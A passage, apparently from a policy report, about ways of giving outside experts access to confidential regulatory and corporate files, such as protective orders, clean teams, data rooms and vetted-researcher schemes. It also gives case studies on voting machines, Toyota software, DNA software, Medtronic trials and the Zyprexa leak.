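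If the staff approve her request, the standard schedule gives them about another 20 days to prepare the documents and the secrecy terms. She signs a nondisclosure agreement and has 25 days after receiving the documents to file objections based on them. If the staff refuse her request, she has five days to challenge the decision before a presiding officer. A stricter procedure, which includes fingerprinting and a background check, covers information about protecting a plant against attack.

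Flyers Rights had no comparable procedure for the 737 MAX. Its specialists might have passed a similar test, but the FAA didn't offer passengers a licensing hearing in which to use the files. The nuclear procedure may change, because President Trump's order of May 2025 also directed the NRC to streamline its hearings.

### How much need must an agency show?

A statute requires the trade agencies to give outsiders access, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on its own policy and lost in court. It was reviewing AT&T's purchase of DirecTV and Comcast's proposed deal with Time Warner Cable and Charter. The companies in the two deals were five of the world's seven largest distributors of television programming, according to the D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington. The FCC asked them for confidential documents, including contracts with television programmers,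 and planned to let other participants in the reviews examine these under a protective order.

CBS and other programmers objected, although they weren't the companies seeking to merge. The contracts showed what each distributor paid for their channels, and the programmers feared that other distributors would learn the prices and use them in negotiations. They persuaded the court to block access while it considered the case and then to throw out the FCC's order.

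The court applied a policy that the FCC had adopted in 1998. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a pro-business legal group, the FCC had to make a "persuasive showing" that disclosure served a compelling public interest and that the benefit to its own decision outweighed the harm to the programmers. The court accepted that the FCC had met both requirements. But the FCC had not explained why the contracts were a "necessary link in a chain of evidence" that would resolve an issue before it, which it also had to show. According to Justia's summary of *CBS Corp. v. FCC* (2015), the court also considered the order a substantial departure from the FCC's earlier policy.

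Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the decision relatively narrow, since the court had mostly found that the FCC failed to follow its own rules, which the FCC could correct. The group worried more about the word "necessary", because outsiders will struggle to prove that they need a document they haven't read. The NRC's test is more practical because a neighbour of a nuclear plant has to explain what is missing from the public version, which she can do without seeing the confidential one. A legislature could avoid most of the FCC's difficulty by requiring access in the statute, as Congress did for trade cases, so that officials don't have to justify it for each document.

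The case also shows that a company's filing may contain other companies' secrets as well as its own. Comcast had abandoned its deal by the time of the ruling, but the programmers' prices were still sensitive.

### OpenAI's training data and chat logs

Protective orders already cover some of the most sensitive material held by AI developers. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of using its articles without permission to train AI models. Groups of authors brought similar suits. The plaintiffs needed OpenAI's training data, which was not public, to find out whether the company had copied their work.

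In September 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in the Northern District of California agreed on terms for inspecting the data. The terms were close to the court's template for source code. The authors' lawyers and experts would work in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access, after agreeing to keep the material confidential.

OpenAI gave the *Times*'s experts two virtual machines for searching the data. The experts and the newspaper's lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' saved work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure, and the lawyers said their side had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper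 had requested. Reviewers who work only on a company's own computers depend on the company to preserve their work.

The two sides later fought over users' conversations with ChatGPT, which might show how often it reproduced news articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none were relevant to the case, and offered to search them itself and provide only those that were. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges thought the protective order and the removal of identifying details were enough to protect users' privacy.

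Developers often describe their training data as too valuable to show to outsiders, but these suits are evidence that an opponent's experts can inspect it under court supervision. We can't judge from them how well the arrangement would work for a safety filing, because the experts were looking for copied articles and would have had no general permission to report a dangerous flaw they noticed in a model.

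### One case at a time

Under the California template, the engineer may use the competitor's documents only to pursue, defend or settle the lawsuit in which she received them. If she finds a serious security flaw while comparing the two programs, she can tell her client's outside lawyers, who can raise it with the judge if it bears on the case. She can't take the documents to a regulator, a journalist or another plaintiff suing the same company. The American Association for Justice argues that the ban on sharing makes it harder for lawyers to tell whether a company is withholding incriminating evidence, because they can't compare what it gave each of them.

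Judges can loosen these limits. Reagan describes courts that allowed outsiders, including news organisations, to intervene and seek changes to an order. Another court let a party use the documents in a similar lawsuit. The judge must first consider how much the company relied on the promise of secrecy when it handed over the documents. In some parts of the country, a grand jury's demand for evidence automatically overrides a protective order in a civil case. An expert who tries to get around the order instead of asking the judge risks serious trouble, as one expert did in a case over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa.

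But all this requires a lawsuit by somebody with standing, or an agency proceeding in which outsiders can take part. A researcher who simply suspects that a regulator has misread a confidential filing has neither. Even in a live case, the expert works for one side. If the engineer concludes that the competitor copied nothing, the company that hired her can usually choose not to call her as a witness, and the public may never learn what she found. Most civil cases also settle before trial. Her side then has 60 days to return or destroy the files, and she must still keep their contents secret.

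## Clean teams, data rooms and other access by agreement

A researcher who is not part of a lawsuit and holds no government post can still read confidential files if the files' owner agrees, or if a law sets terms that she can accept. Merging companies routinely sign contracts that give each other's representatives access. Competition authorities, statistical offices and a few regulators offer access on standing terms, and two American law professors have argued that many more regulators could do the same.

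### How merging companies use clean teams

Suppose one maker of aircraft parts wants to buy another. To decide what to offer, the buyer needs to know what the other company charges each customer and what its factories cost to run. But the two are competitors until the deal closes, and will remain so if it falls through. Knowing each other's prices would make it easier for them to raise prices together.

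Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, warned in 2018 that merging companies can break the law by exchanging prices, costs or strategic plans before closing, even if the merger itself is harmless. The FTC once did not challenge a merger between hair transplant companies but brought a case because their chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future price floors, discounts and expansion plans.

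A more serious case ended in January 2025. Two oil companies under common management, XCL and Verdun, had agreed to buy a third, EP. According to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2025), EP gave XCL almost unlimited access to its site designs, customer contracts, prices and daily production reports in the months after signing, without adequate safeguards. Another law firm, Freshfields, writes that Verdun noticed some of EP's contracts were below the market price and directed EP to charge more next time. The companies paid $5.6 million, a US record for "gun jumping", or taking control of a business before the waiting period for regulators' review ends.

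Lawyers use clean teams to avoid this. Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) is a typical example. Tinicum and Blackstone, two American investment firms, were considering buying Senior, a British engineering company that makes aircraft parts, and the three signed the agreement in March 2026. Each side lists its team members by name and needs the other's written consent to add one. Members may not work in pricing, sales, marketing, or research and development in any area where the companies compete, although the parties can agree in writing to limited exceptions. Outside lawyers and bankers may also join.

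If the deal fails, the companies may not move a team member into any of those jobs for twelve months. For someone who leaves the team early, the twelve months start on the day she last had access. This partly closes the gap in the FDA's rules on advisers' later jobs, but the ban binds only the companies that signed the agreement. It would not stop a member from resigning and joining another manufacturer's pricing department, although she would still have to keep the information secret.

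The team's conclusions have to reach the people who will decide on the bid. If a director wants to know whether the merger would save money, a team member drafts the relevant passage and sends it to outside competition lawyers, who cut or combine the figures until they are no longer commercially sensitive. The lawyers might allow a total for savings across all factories, but they would remove the profit margin on a single contract. Information that can't be made safe this way stays inside the team.

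Lawyers for the company that received the data make this check, even though the secrets belong to the other company. The receiving company has its own reason to be careful, because competition authorities can punish it if the figures reach its sales staff. The FTC advises lawyers who find an improper exchange to report it before the agency finds it.

When talks end, members have ten working days to return or destroy the data, apart from automatic backups and records that the law requires them to keep. The FTC also suggests requiring bidders to destroy any of their own analysis that used the data. Tinicum's agreement sets no fine for a breach, so an injured company would have to sue under English contract law. The agreement also lets each company withhold any information for any reason.

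### When the reader serves the public

Senior had a reason to open its books to Tinicum and Blackstone, because its shareholders might receive a good offer. A company that files a safety report has no similar reason to show it to a critic, and under a contract like Senior's it could end access whenever the questions became awkward. Agreements between AI developers and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff, have the same weakness.

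The lawyers' usual methods of removing secrets also suit buyers better than the public. A buyer can value a business from totals and averages, but an average across five drugs doesn't tell a patient whether one of them contains a dangerous impurity. Hiding the company's identity is also impossible when the finding is about that company. Whoever checks a public reader's report would have to ask whether a rival could use a passage to compete, rather than whether the passage is commercially sensitive, because nearly any bad news about a product is.

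The twelve-month ban would also be harder to apply. Blackstone can move an analyst to other work for a year and keep paying him. A university chemist or freelance engineer has no employer who can do that, and a year without research in her own field might end her career. A regulator that wanted such a ban would probably have to pay her for the lost work or limit the ban to the product she had reviewed.

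### The European Commission's data rooms

When the European Commission objects to a merger or accuses a company of breaking competition law, it sends the company a statement of objections, and EU law then entitles the company to see the evidence. Some of that evidence is other companies' sales, costs and bids, which officials have a duty to protect. The Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* presents the data room as an exceptional measure for respecting both the right to see evidence and the right to confidentiality.

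Suppose a truck maker wants to buy a competitor, and the Commission's economists have used sales data from the whole industry to predict that prices would rise. The buyer's outside economists can see the data, though its own staff can't. These outside economists sign a secrecy agreement and work under supervision in a room that the Commission controls. *Tabel de concordanță* (2026), by Moldova's competition authority, Consiliul Concurenței, reproduces the Commission's guidance in Romanian beside the authority's own draft rules. Under that guidance, outside advisers should be able to check how officials collected and cleaned the data, reproduce the analysis and test how robust it is. The Commission can put its own code in the room for this purpose.

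The economists write up their results in the data room. Officials check the report for other companies' secrets, and only the report may leave the room. According to the European Union's *Access to the case file and protection of confidential information* (2019), a note to the OECD, the company may use what it learns only in the competition proceedings.

Data rooms are well suited to outsiders who want to check a regulator's work. The aviation specialists in the 737 MAX case would have needed this kind of access to rerun Boeing's and the FAA's analysis and see whether it held up. But Commission officials decide whether to open a data room, and they consider the risk of leaks, the staff time and the deadline for the case. The rooms mostly hold numbers, and the Commission has included documents such as internal strategy papers in only a few cases. It normally gives no access to its own internal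 documents. A company unhappy with its access can complain to the Hearing Officer, an arbiter who is independent of the competition department.

Strict conditions can make a data room nearly useless. In 2013 Britain's Competition Commission, which was investigating private hospitals, let the hospitals send three outside advisers to a data room on two days. The advisers could not copy confidential data, make notes of it or take notes away. The hospitals sued. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Appeal Tribunal rules that use of data rooms is lawful* (2013) reports that the judges accepted data rooms in principle but criticised the conditions, because advisers needed to take notes, test the authority's models and come back for another look.

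An alternative is the confidentiality ring, in which named advisers receive the documents and can read them in their own offices. In the EU version, the company that owns the documents and the company under investigation agree on who may read them and for what purpose, and the company under investigation gives up its right to get them from the Commission. Officials then don't have to prepare redacted versions. At a roundtable held by the CMA, Britain's competition authority, participants generally preferred rings because they cost less and give advisers more freedom. They thought signed undertakings and professional rules would usually prevent leaks. That assumption is safer for lawyers than for academics, as it is in US trade cases.

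Both arrangements exist to help a company defend itself. A consumer group or an academic who thinks the Commission has been too lenient usually cannot get access. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, has asked the Commission to open its data rooms to civil society on the same terms as economic consultants. The CMA gives third parties access only in very exceptional cases.

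### Access that a law offers to outsiders

The most open scheme concerns pesticides. In 1978 Congress amended the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act to let the public read manufacturers' studies of how a registered pesticide affects people, wildlife and the environment. Manufacturers worried that a rival would use their expensive studies to get its own product approved. Morten notes that in the United States, a rival that relies on the studies must compensate the company that paid for them. That rule doesn't protect manufacturers when a rival seeks approval abroad.

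Congress therefore barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from knowingly giving the studies to companies that make or sell pesticides outside the United States, unless the manufacturer consents. Anyone else who wants to read the studies must affirm that they aren't acting for such a company and won't deliberately or carelessly pass the data to one. The EPA keeps a list of readers and tells the manufacturer who they are. Lying in the affirmation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

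The reader needs no scientific credentials and doesn't have to explain why she wants the data. She can tell a newspaper that a weedkiller harms bees and describe the study that showed it, but putting the full study online would be risky because a foreign producer could find it. The EPA generally withholds manufacturing processes and the identity of inactive ingredients. Congress could allow this much access because the harm it feared came from one use of the data by one kind of company. A secret formula is harder to protect with an affirmation, because a single careless reader could reveal it to everyone.

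The US Census Bureau is much stricter. The law requires it to keep the detailed figures it collects from companies secret, but it can swear in outside researchers as temporary staff. They must pass a background check and propose a project that benefits the Bureau's work. They then work in a secure research centre, often on a university campus, and the Bureau checks their results before they can take them out. Their oath lasts for life, and breaking it can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

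This resembles the FDA's appointment of the university chemist, except that the economist brings her own question. But the law forbids her to publish anything that identifies a particular company. She can report that factories in an industry cut jobs after a wave of mergers, but not that a named company did, so the public couldn't learn from this scheme whether one manufacturer's safety filing was sound.

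Europe's newest scheme, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, does allow researchers to study individual companies. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for internal data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. Most of the other schemes mainly require a promise of confidentiality instead.

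The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base vets the researchers and sends the platform a formal request. For many of the largest platforms, that is the Irish regulator. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides.

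The Commission's detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. They require platforms to describe the data that researchers can request, and they let the regulator choose the method of access based on how sensitive the data is, for instance by requiring researchers to work in a secure environment. The regulator has up to 80 working days to handle an application, so a request made on the first day might not have reached the platform until late February 2026. By comparison, lawyers in a US trade case can get a company's confidential figures in about two weeks.

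In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for hindering researchers' access to data that was already public. A separate part of Article 40 covers that access. Public data is much less sensitive than what vetted researchers can request, so the fine is only indirect evidence of how the Commission would handle a dispute over trade secrets.

### Bounded gardens

The idea of giving selected outsiders access to corporate secrets predates the Digital Services Act. In *Private Data, Public Safety*, the legal scholar Mary Fan (2015) observed that companies hold much of the information that could protect the public, such as records of counterfeit medicines or secret settlements over deadly car defects. She proposed "bounded access", which would let trained researchers see this information under the supervision of institutional review boards, the committees that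 oversee research on human subjects. Applicants would have to show that they could follow a plan to protect the data and would use it to address important health and safety issues. The public would get a short version of the technical information given to experts.

To reassure companies, Fan suggests combining their data and removing the names of firms and product lines. An epidemiologist could still discover that a type of tyre fails in hot weather, but, as with census data, nobody could use the results to check whether a particular company had told its regulator the truth. Fan also notes that no general law gives the public access to health and safety information, so her model would probably need new legislation to cover companies that refuse to take part.

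Morten builds on her work but focuses on secrets that regulators already hold. He argues that FOIA's all-or-nothing choice doesn't apply when an agency shares information on its own initiative, so the agency can choose the readers and set conditions. He compares this to a walled garden whose keeper lets in careful visitors and keeps out competitors.

An applicant would describe her qualifications, project and security arrangements. The agency could reject anyone who seemed unable to use the data well, unable to tell the public what she found, or likely to compete with the company. Those it admitted would sign an agreement banning commercial use and further sharing. The agreement could also require them to report dangers to the agency promptly, publish their findings and destroy the data afterwards. Anyone who broke it could face a fine and a ban from the scheme. Technical limits, such as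 letting readers search a database but not download it, would add protection. Morten suggests that the FAA could have shown outside groups enough of Boeing's MCAS code to test the company's claims, but not enough to build a competing product.

An agency can supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires by issuing a regulation, provided that it follows the proper public process and Congress has given it enough power over the information. Morten could find no case of anyone being imprisoned or dismissed under the Act. Some agencies would need Congress to act, because statutes bar the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission from revealing trade secrets and the FDA from revealing secret manufacturing processes. The page about purification in the earlier FDA example would therefore stay outside the garden, although the chemist could still read it as a government employee.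 The FDA would also have to change its rule that a record properly shown to one member of the public becomes available to everyone.

Morten's main evidence that gardens work comes from existing schemes. The National Institutes of Health has shared data from heart, lung and blood research with hundreds of applicants, and he found no reported misuse. By September 2022, about 40 organisations had qualified for detailed data on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In a favourable review of his article for the online journal Jotwell, FOIA expert Margaret Kwoka noted that these schemes more often protect patients' privacy than companies' secrets. A researcher has little to gain from leaking a patient's heart scan, but a rival company might pay a great deal for a drug maker's formula.

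### Leaks, compensation and staff time

Companies' most obvious objection is that secrets will leak. Morten replies that consumer groups and academics rarely want to compete with the companies they study, and that sharing a trade secret under a duty of confidence doesn't usually destroy its legal protection. A company may well lose sales if researchers show that its product is dangerous, but he cites a Supreme Court opinion that distinguishes this from losing an advantage over competitors. His answer is weaker for people who read the files and later join a competitor. An agreement can forbid commercial use, but a company would struggle to prove that an engineer's new design drew on a file she read two years before. A cooling-off period like the one in Senior's agreement would be easier to enforce, because the company would only need to know where she works.

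Companies can also argue that disclosure takes their property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for revealing trade secrets filed while the law promised confidentiality, but not for those filed without such a promise. An agency that starts a new filing system can avoid most of the problem by not promising to keep filings secret from approved readers. For older files, Morten argues, a court can make the government pay but can't stop a disclosure that serves the public, and excluding competitors should keep the compensation small. He found only one case since 1979 in which a court relied on the Trade Secrets Act to stop an agency from voluntarily releasing alleged trade secrets. In that case, the Navy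 had planned to show a contractor's drawings to rival bidders.

The objection about staff time is harder to answer. Staff have to vet applicants, draft agreements and watch for breaches, and writing the regulation alone can take years. Morten argues that agencies already bear similar costs. The FDA spent over $300 million on FOIA requests between 2008 and 2017, much of it on blacking out documents line by line. An agency could skip that step if it showed whole files to readers under a duty of secrecy. But Morten also reports that most FOIA requests come from commercial users, often trying to learn about competitors. Controlled access would exclude them, so they would presumably keep filing FOIA requests.

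An agency may also have the legal power to disclose information and not use it. Since 1978 an EPA rule has allowed the agency to disclose secret pesticide formulas at public hearings, but Morten believes it has never done so.

### How much silence a regulator may demand

A 2014 Canadian law lets Health Canada, the national drug regulator, give confidential business information to someone whose work protects or promotes public health, without the company's consent. Peter Doshi, a researcher at the University of Maryland, asked for unpublished trial data on vaccines against human papillomavirus and on flu drugs, including Tamiflu. Health Canada told him to sign a confidentiality agreement first. He refused because he wanted to publish what he found, and Health Canada turned him down.

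In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court ruled that Health Canada's refusal to give Doshi trial data unless he signed a confidentiality agreement was unreasonable. Doshi then received the data without signing. Grammond found that Parliament had passed the law to expose trial data to independent scrutiny, and that a policy of requiring confidentiality from every applicant worked against that purpose. He also found that Health Canada had not given proper weight to Doshi's freedom of expression.

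The ruling was about a blanket demand for silence over evidence of whether medicines work. Under it, a regulator could still insist on secrecy for a particular document, such as a description of a manufacturing process, if it can explain why. An American researcher would probably have a weaker case, because a regulator could rely on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Rhinehart*.

Health Canada still uses confidentiality agreements. Under guidance it issued in March 2019, which Morten describes, people who receive business secrets may use them only for their approved project and must keep them confidential. But the regulator expects them to publish findings that add to knowledge of the drug, and to report any safety problem to it.

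Health Canada also began to publish much of the material that Doshi had fought for. Since 2019 it has posted trial data on approved medicines, with trade secrets and patients' identities removed, and by February 2023 the collection covered more than 340 products. Anyone can use it with few restrictions. One academic group used the OxyContin files to show that regulators in Canada, the United States and elsewhere had approved the painkiller without evaluating the risks of misuse and addiction.

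## Case reports of what outside experts found and what went wrong

The academics who used Canada's OxyContin files found something that several regulators had missed, and discoveries like that get published. Experts who review a confidential file and conclude that the regulator was right usually publish nothing, so the record overrepresents regulators' mistakes. Lawsuits skew it further, because each side pays its own experts and doesn't have to call those whose findings don't help its case.

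We can't use published cases to estimate how often outside readers find problems or leak information. Official breach counts are a better guide to leaks. But a well-documented case can show that something is possible and, if an arrangement failed, which part failed.

### California's voting machines

California's Secretary of State decides which voting machines counties may use. When Debra Bowen took office in January 2007, computer scientists had been warning for years that someone could tamper with electronic voting systems. Few could check the machines in use, because the manufacturers kept the source code secret.

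Bowen contracted with the University of California to assemble review teams. In May, the California Secretary of State (2007) published a plan based on a recommendation by the committee that drafts US voting-system guidelines. The researchers would get the complete source code, documentation and working machines, and would make a largely open-ended search for weaknesses. They would also consider attacks by dishonest employees of the manufacturer.

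The work started on May 31, according to EFF, a digital-rights group, and took about two months. Government Technology reported that the teams examined systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some researchers read code while "red teams" tried to break into the machines.

Matt Blaze of the University of Pennsylvania led the eight people who read Sequoia's code. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) reported serious weaknesses throughout. The reviewers could easily get around the encryption in every case they examined, partly because Sequoia had built the keys permanently into the system. The team reading Diebold's code found that an attacker who had access to one machine could plant a virus that would spread to others.

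The researchers published their findings but put the details most useful to an attacker in confidential annexes for Bowen's office. The source code reports were public on August 2, but Bowen's office took longer to release a separate set of reviews of the manufacturers' documentation. In September, Gideon (2007) complained in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* that these reviews were still unreleased and that the press office couldn't say when they would appear.

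On August 3 Bowen withdrew her approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. For Diebold and Sequoia, she limited most polling places to one touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities. She also withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus, used in Los Angeles County, because its maker, ES&S, had not supplied what the reviewers needed in time. ES&S then cooperated. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists a source code report on InkaVote Plus dated October 2 and a conditional approval dated January 2, 2008, a month before the presidential primary. Bowen could get the code because she could make a company that refused lose its customers in the state, a power that an academic with a contract doesn't have.

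Sequoia objected that the researchers had attacked its machines in a laboratory, with weeks of free access and none of the locks, seals and poll workers that protect a real election. That is a fair point about how likely an attack would be. The teams showed that attacks could work but had no evidence that anyone had tried one. But the more important result for anyone who wants outsiders to check a regulator's work is that university researchers needed only two months to find serious flaws in systems that federal and state testers had passed.

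The practice of writing separate public and confidential reports continued after the first review. In February 2008 a commercial testing firm examined another ES&S system for Bowen's office. The firm wrote public reports on each area and private ones with more detail on security, according to the California Secretary of State's *Summary of Results from California Testing*.

### Toyota's engine software

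In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many owners said neither problem explained why their cars had sped up, and some engineers suspected the software that controls the throttle. Two groups of outsiders examined that software, one for the government and later one for people suing Toyota.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Toyota gave NASA's engineers more than 280,000 lines of source code, which they studied for ten months along with the electronics. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause a large, dangerous opening of the throttle. They also warned that the software was too complex for anyone to prove it safe, and that failing to find a fault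 did not rule it out as a cause. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further and ruled out an electronic cause, telling reporters, "The verdict is in." NASA published its report with parts of the software analysis blacked out, so engineers elsewhere couldn't easily judge whether his certainty was justified.

Two months later Toyota agreed to show the code to the plaintiffs' experts. It was confident that they would find no defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011).

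The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which runs inside machines such as cars and pacemakers. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes the work. From January 2012, Barr led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. The code covered models from about 2002 to 2010, according to his trial slides. In April 2013 he completed a report of more than 800 pages.

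That October he testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. He told the jury that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle, and that the safety checks wouldn't reliably catch the failure.

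NASA had concentrated on the software of the same model, which allows a rare comparison of two reviews of nearly the same material. Part of the difference may come from what Toyota told NASA. Barr testified that NASA believed the Camry's main processor had memory that detected and corrected such errors, but it didn't. Toyota had also estimated that the program used 41 percent of a critical area of memory, while Barr calculated about 94 percent. If the program filled that area, it could overwrite other data. Officials had also trusted Boeing's account of MCAS, but NASA's engineers were vulnerable to a company's mistakes about its own product even though they had the code.

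Barr's conclusions also have weaknesses. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose and paid him, and he had far more time than NASA to look for something that could have caused a crash. He also had no record of what the software was doing when Bookout crashed. Engineers debating the trial in a mailing-list thread, *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, noted that the experts had found plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration but no direct link to that crash. Most engineers couldn't check either side's findings. One contributor to the thread supposed that NASA had never inspected the source code.

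A court tests a paid expert in ways that a regulator may not test its own. Toyota's lawyers questioned Barr under oath for a parallel federal case and then asked the judge to strike his report, arguing that he was introducing a new theory of the defect (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). In Oklahoma, Toyota brought its own software expert, from the consulting firm Exponent, and suggested that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, according to slides by Koopman (2014), a Carnegie Mellon professor who also testified for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that she had been braking.

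The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could add punitive damages, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers. The code and Barr's full report stayed confidential, but because he had testified in open court, anyone could read the transcript, and he and Koopman could explain their reasoning in talks and articles. Barr also credits his team's first round of reports, in summer 2012, with a settlement worth over a billion dollars for owners whose cars had lost value, though companies settle for many reasons and Toyota denied that the software was defective. The trial probably raised the price of the later settlements, but NHTSA didn't change its position and ordered no recall of the software.

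### New York's DNA software

New York City's crime laboratory wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. FST estimated how much more likely the sample would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if he hadn't. The lab used it in about 1,350 criminal cases over roughly five years, and for most of that time defence lawyers could not see the code.

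Police found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying, and federal prosecutors charged him with illegal possession. FST, the New York crime lab's DNA analysis software, gave a figure of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the source code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether the DNA evidence was reliable enough to use at trial, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reported. She was the first judge to make the lab hand over the code. Her protective order barred Johnson's lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it.

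His side's expert, the computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded part of the DNA data before making its calculation. This could raise or lower the result, and the analyst might not notice. Adams wrote in a sworn statement that the program's correctness was seriously in doubt. The lab defended its work. Other scientists could not judge who was right, because the public could read only a redacted version of the statement.

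The secrecy was hardest on people outside the case. If Adams was right, his finding mattered to anyone convicted with FST evidence, but he couldn't tell their lawyers what he had seen. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, asked Caproni to lift the order. She did so in October 2017, and ProPublica posted the code online. By then the lab had replaced FST with a commercial program, and defence lawyers had asked the state's inspector general to investigate.

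Caproni had little commercial harm to weigh, because a city laboratory has no competitors who could take its customers. A company could make a much stronger case for keeping its code secret. EFF and ACLU addressed that situation in 2020, in a federal case involving a privately owned DNA program. They argued that defence experts must be able to read the code, and that the First Amendment lets a court restrict public access to it no more than necessary.

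### Two readings of Medtronic's trials

The FDA approved Medtronic's InFuse in 2002 for certain operations on the lower spine. It contains rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, and surgeons use it to join vertebrae without taking bone from the patient's hip. Medtronic sponsored the main trials. In June 2011 *The Spine Journal* published articles alleging that researchers with undisclosed financial ties to the company had failed to report the product's risks, according to BioCentury's *InFuse Bone Graft* (2013).

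Medtronic responded that August by agreeing to let outsiders reanalyse its data. It gave its individual patient records to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. Yale invited proposals and chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. York describes the terms as "unrestricted independent scrutiny". Medtronic paid for the reviews but neither picked the reviewers nor controlled what they could publish, which removed the weakness of a contract like Senior's.

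The two teams analysed the same data separately and published together in June 2013. York's researchers analysed 1,408 patients in 11 randomised trials. After two years the protein had raised the rate of successful fusion by 12 percent, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 23 percent, according to the Congress of Neurological Surgeons. Patients given the protein also had slightly less pain, but the difference was too small to matter to them, and they had more pain soon after the operation.

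The Oregon team's *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (2013) used 13 randomised trials and 31 other studies. It concluded that the protein had no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and might cause important harms. It also found that the early journal articles had misrepresented the results, partly by reporting them selectively. BioCentury's *Independent reviews of Medtronic's InFuse published* reported that cancer was more common after two years among patients who received the protein, but that the numbers were small and the cancers were of different kinds. York's researchers called the cancer evidence inconclusive.

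Christine Laine, who edited the journal that published both reviews, wrote that the two groups had reached essentially the same conclusions and that this should temper enthusiasm for the product, according to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013). The differences between the reviews are also useful, because they show which findings depend on how a team chose to analyse the data. A surgeon who read only York's review might put more weight on the better fusion rate, and one who read only Oregon's might worry more about cancer.

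Of the four discoveries, the Medtronic one gives the best evidence that access itself helped. Neither team was working for the company's opponents, and their conclusions went against the interests of Medtronic, which funded them. But Medtronic agreed to share its data only after a public scandal and nine years of sales. The Oregon team wrote that doctors and patients would have been better informed if the company had disclosed all the data earlier.

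The teams also couldn't correct flaws in the trials themselves, which made access to the data less valuable. The staff who judged the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, and the trials recorded harms poorly, so some side effects may be missing from the data.

The BMJ's *First reviews are published* reported that Yale then offered the data to other researchers who had further questions. The next year Johnson & Johnson began using the YODA Project to handle requests for its own trial data.

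### The Zyprexa leak

About 30,000 people sued Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They said the company had not adequately warned them that the drug could cause obesity and diabetes. To speed up the cases, both sides agreed to a protective order in 2004, and Lilly handed over millions of internal documents.

One of the plaintiffs' law firms hired David Egilman, a doctor, as an expert witness. He signed a promise to obey the order and received confidential documents. Judge Jack Weinstein, who oversaw the federal cases, was angry about what happened next, which he describes in *Memorandum, Final Judgment, Order & Injunction*.

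Egilman wanted the public to see the documents, and he and Alex Berenson, a *New York Times* reporter, discussed how to get around the order. The order allowed for the possibility that another court might subpoena the documents. Berenson gave Egilman the name of James Gottstein, a lawyer and mental health campaigner in Alaska, who joined an unrelated court case there and used it to subpoena the documents from Egilman. Egilman notified Lilly of the subpoena. Gottstein then issued an amended one with an earlier deadline, which he and Egilman concealed from Lilly until it was too late to object.

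Gottstein sent copies to Berenson and more than a dozen others, including congressional staff and mental health activists, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. On December 17, 2006, the *Times* reported on its front page that Lilly had played down the risks of Zyprexa. The next day it reported that the company had promoted the drug for uses the FDA had not approved. The newspaper's lawyer later said Weinstein vastly overstated Berenson's role.

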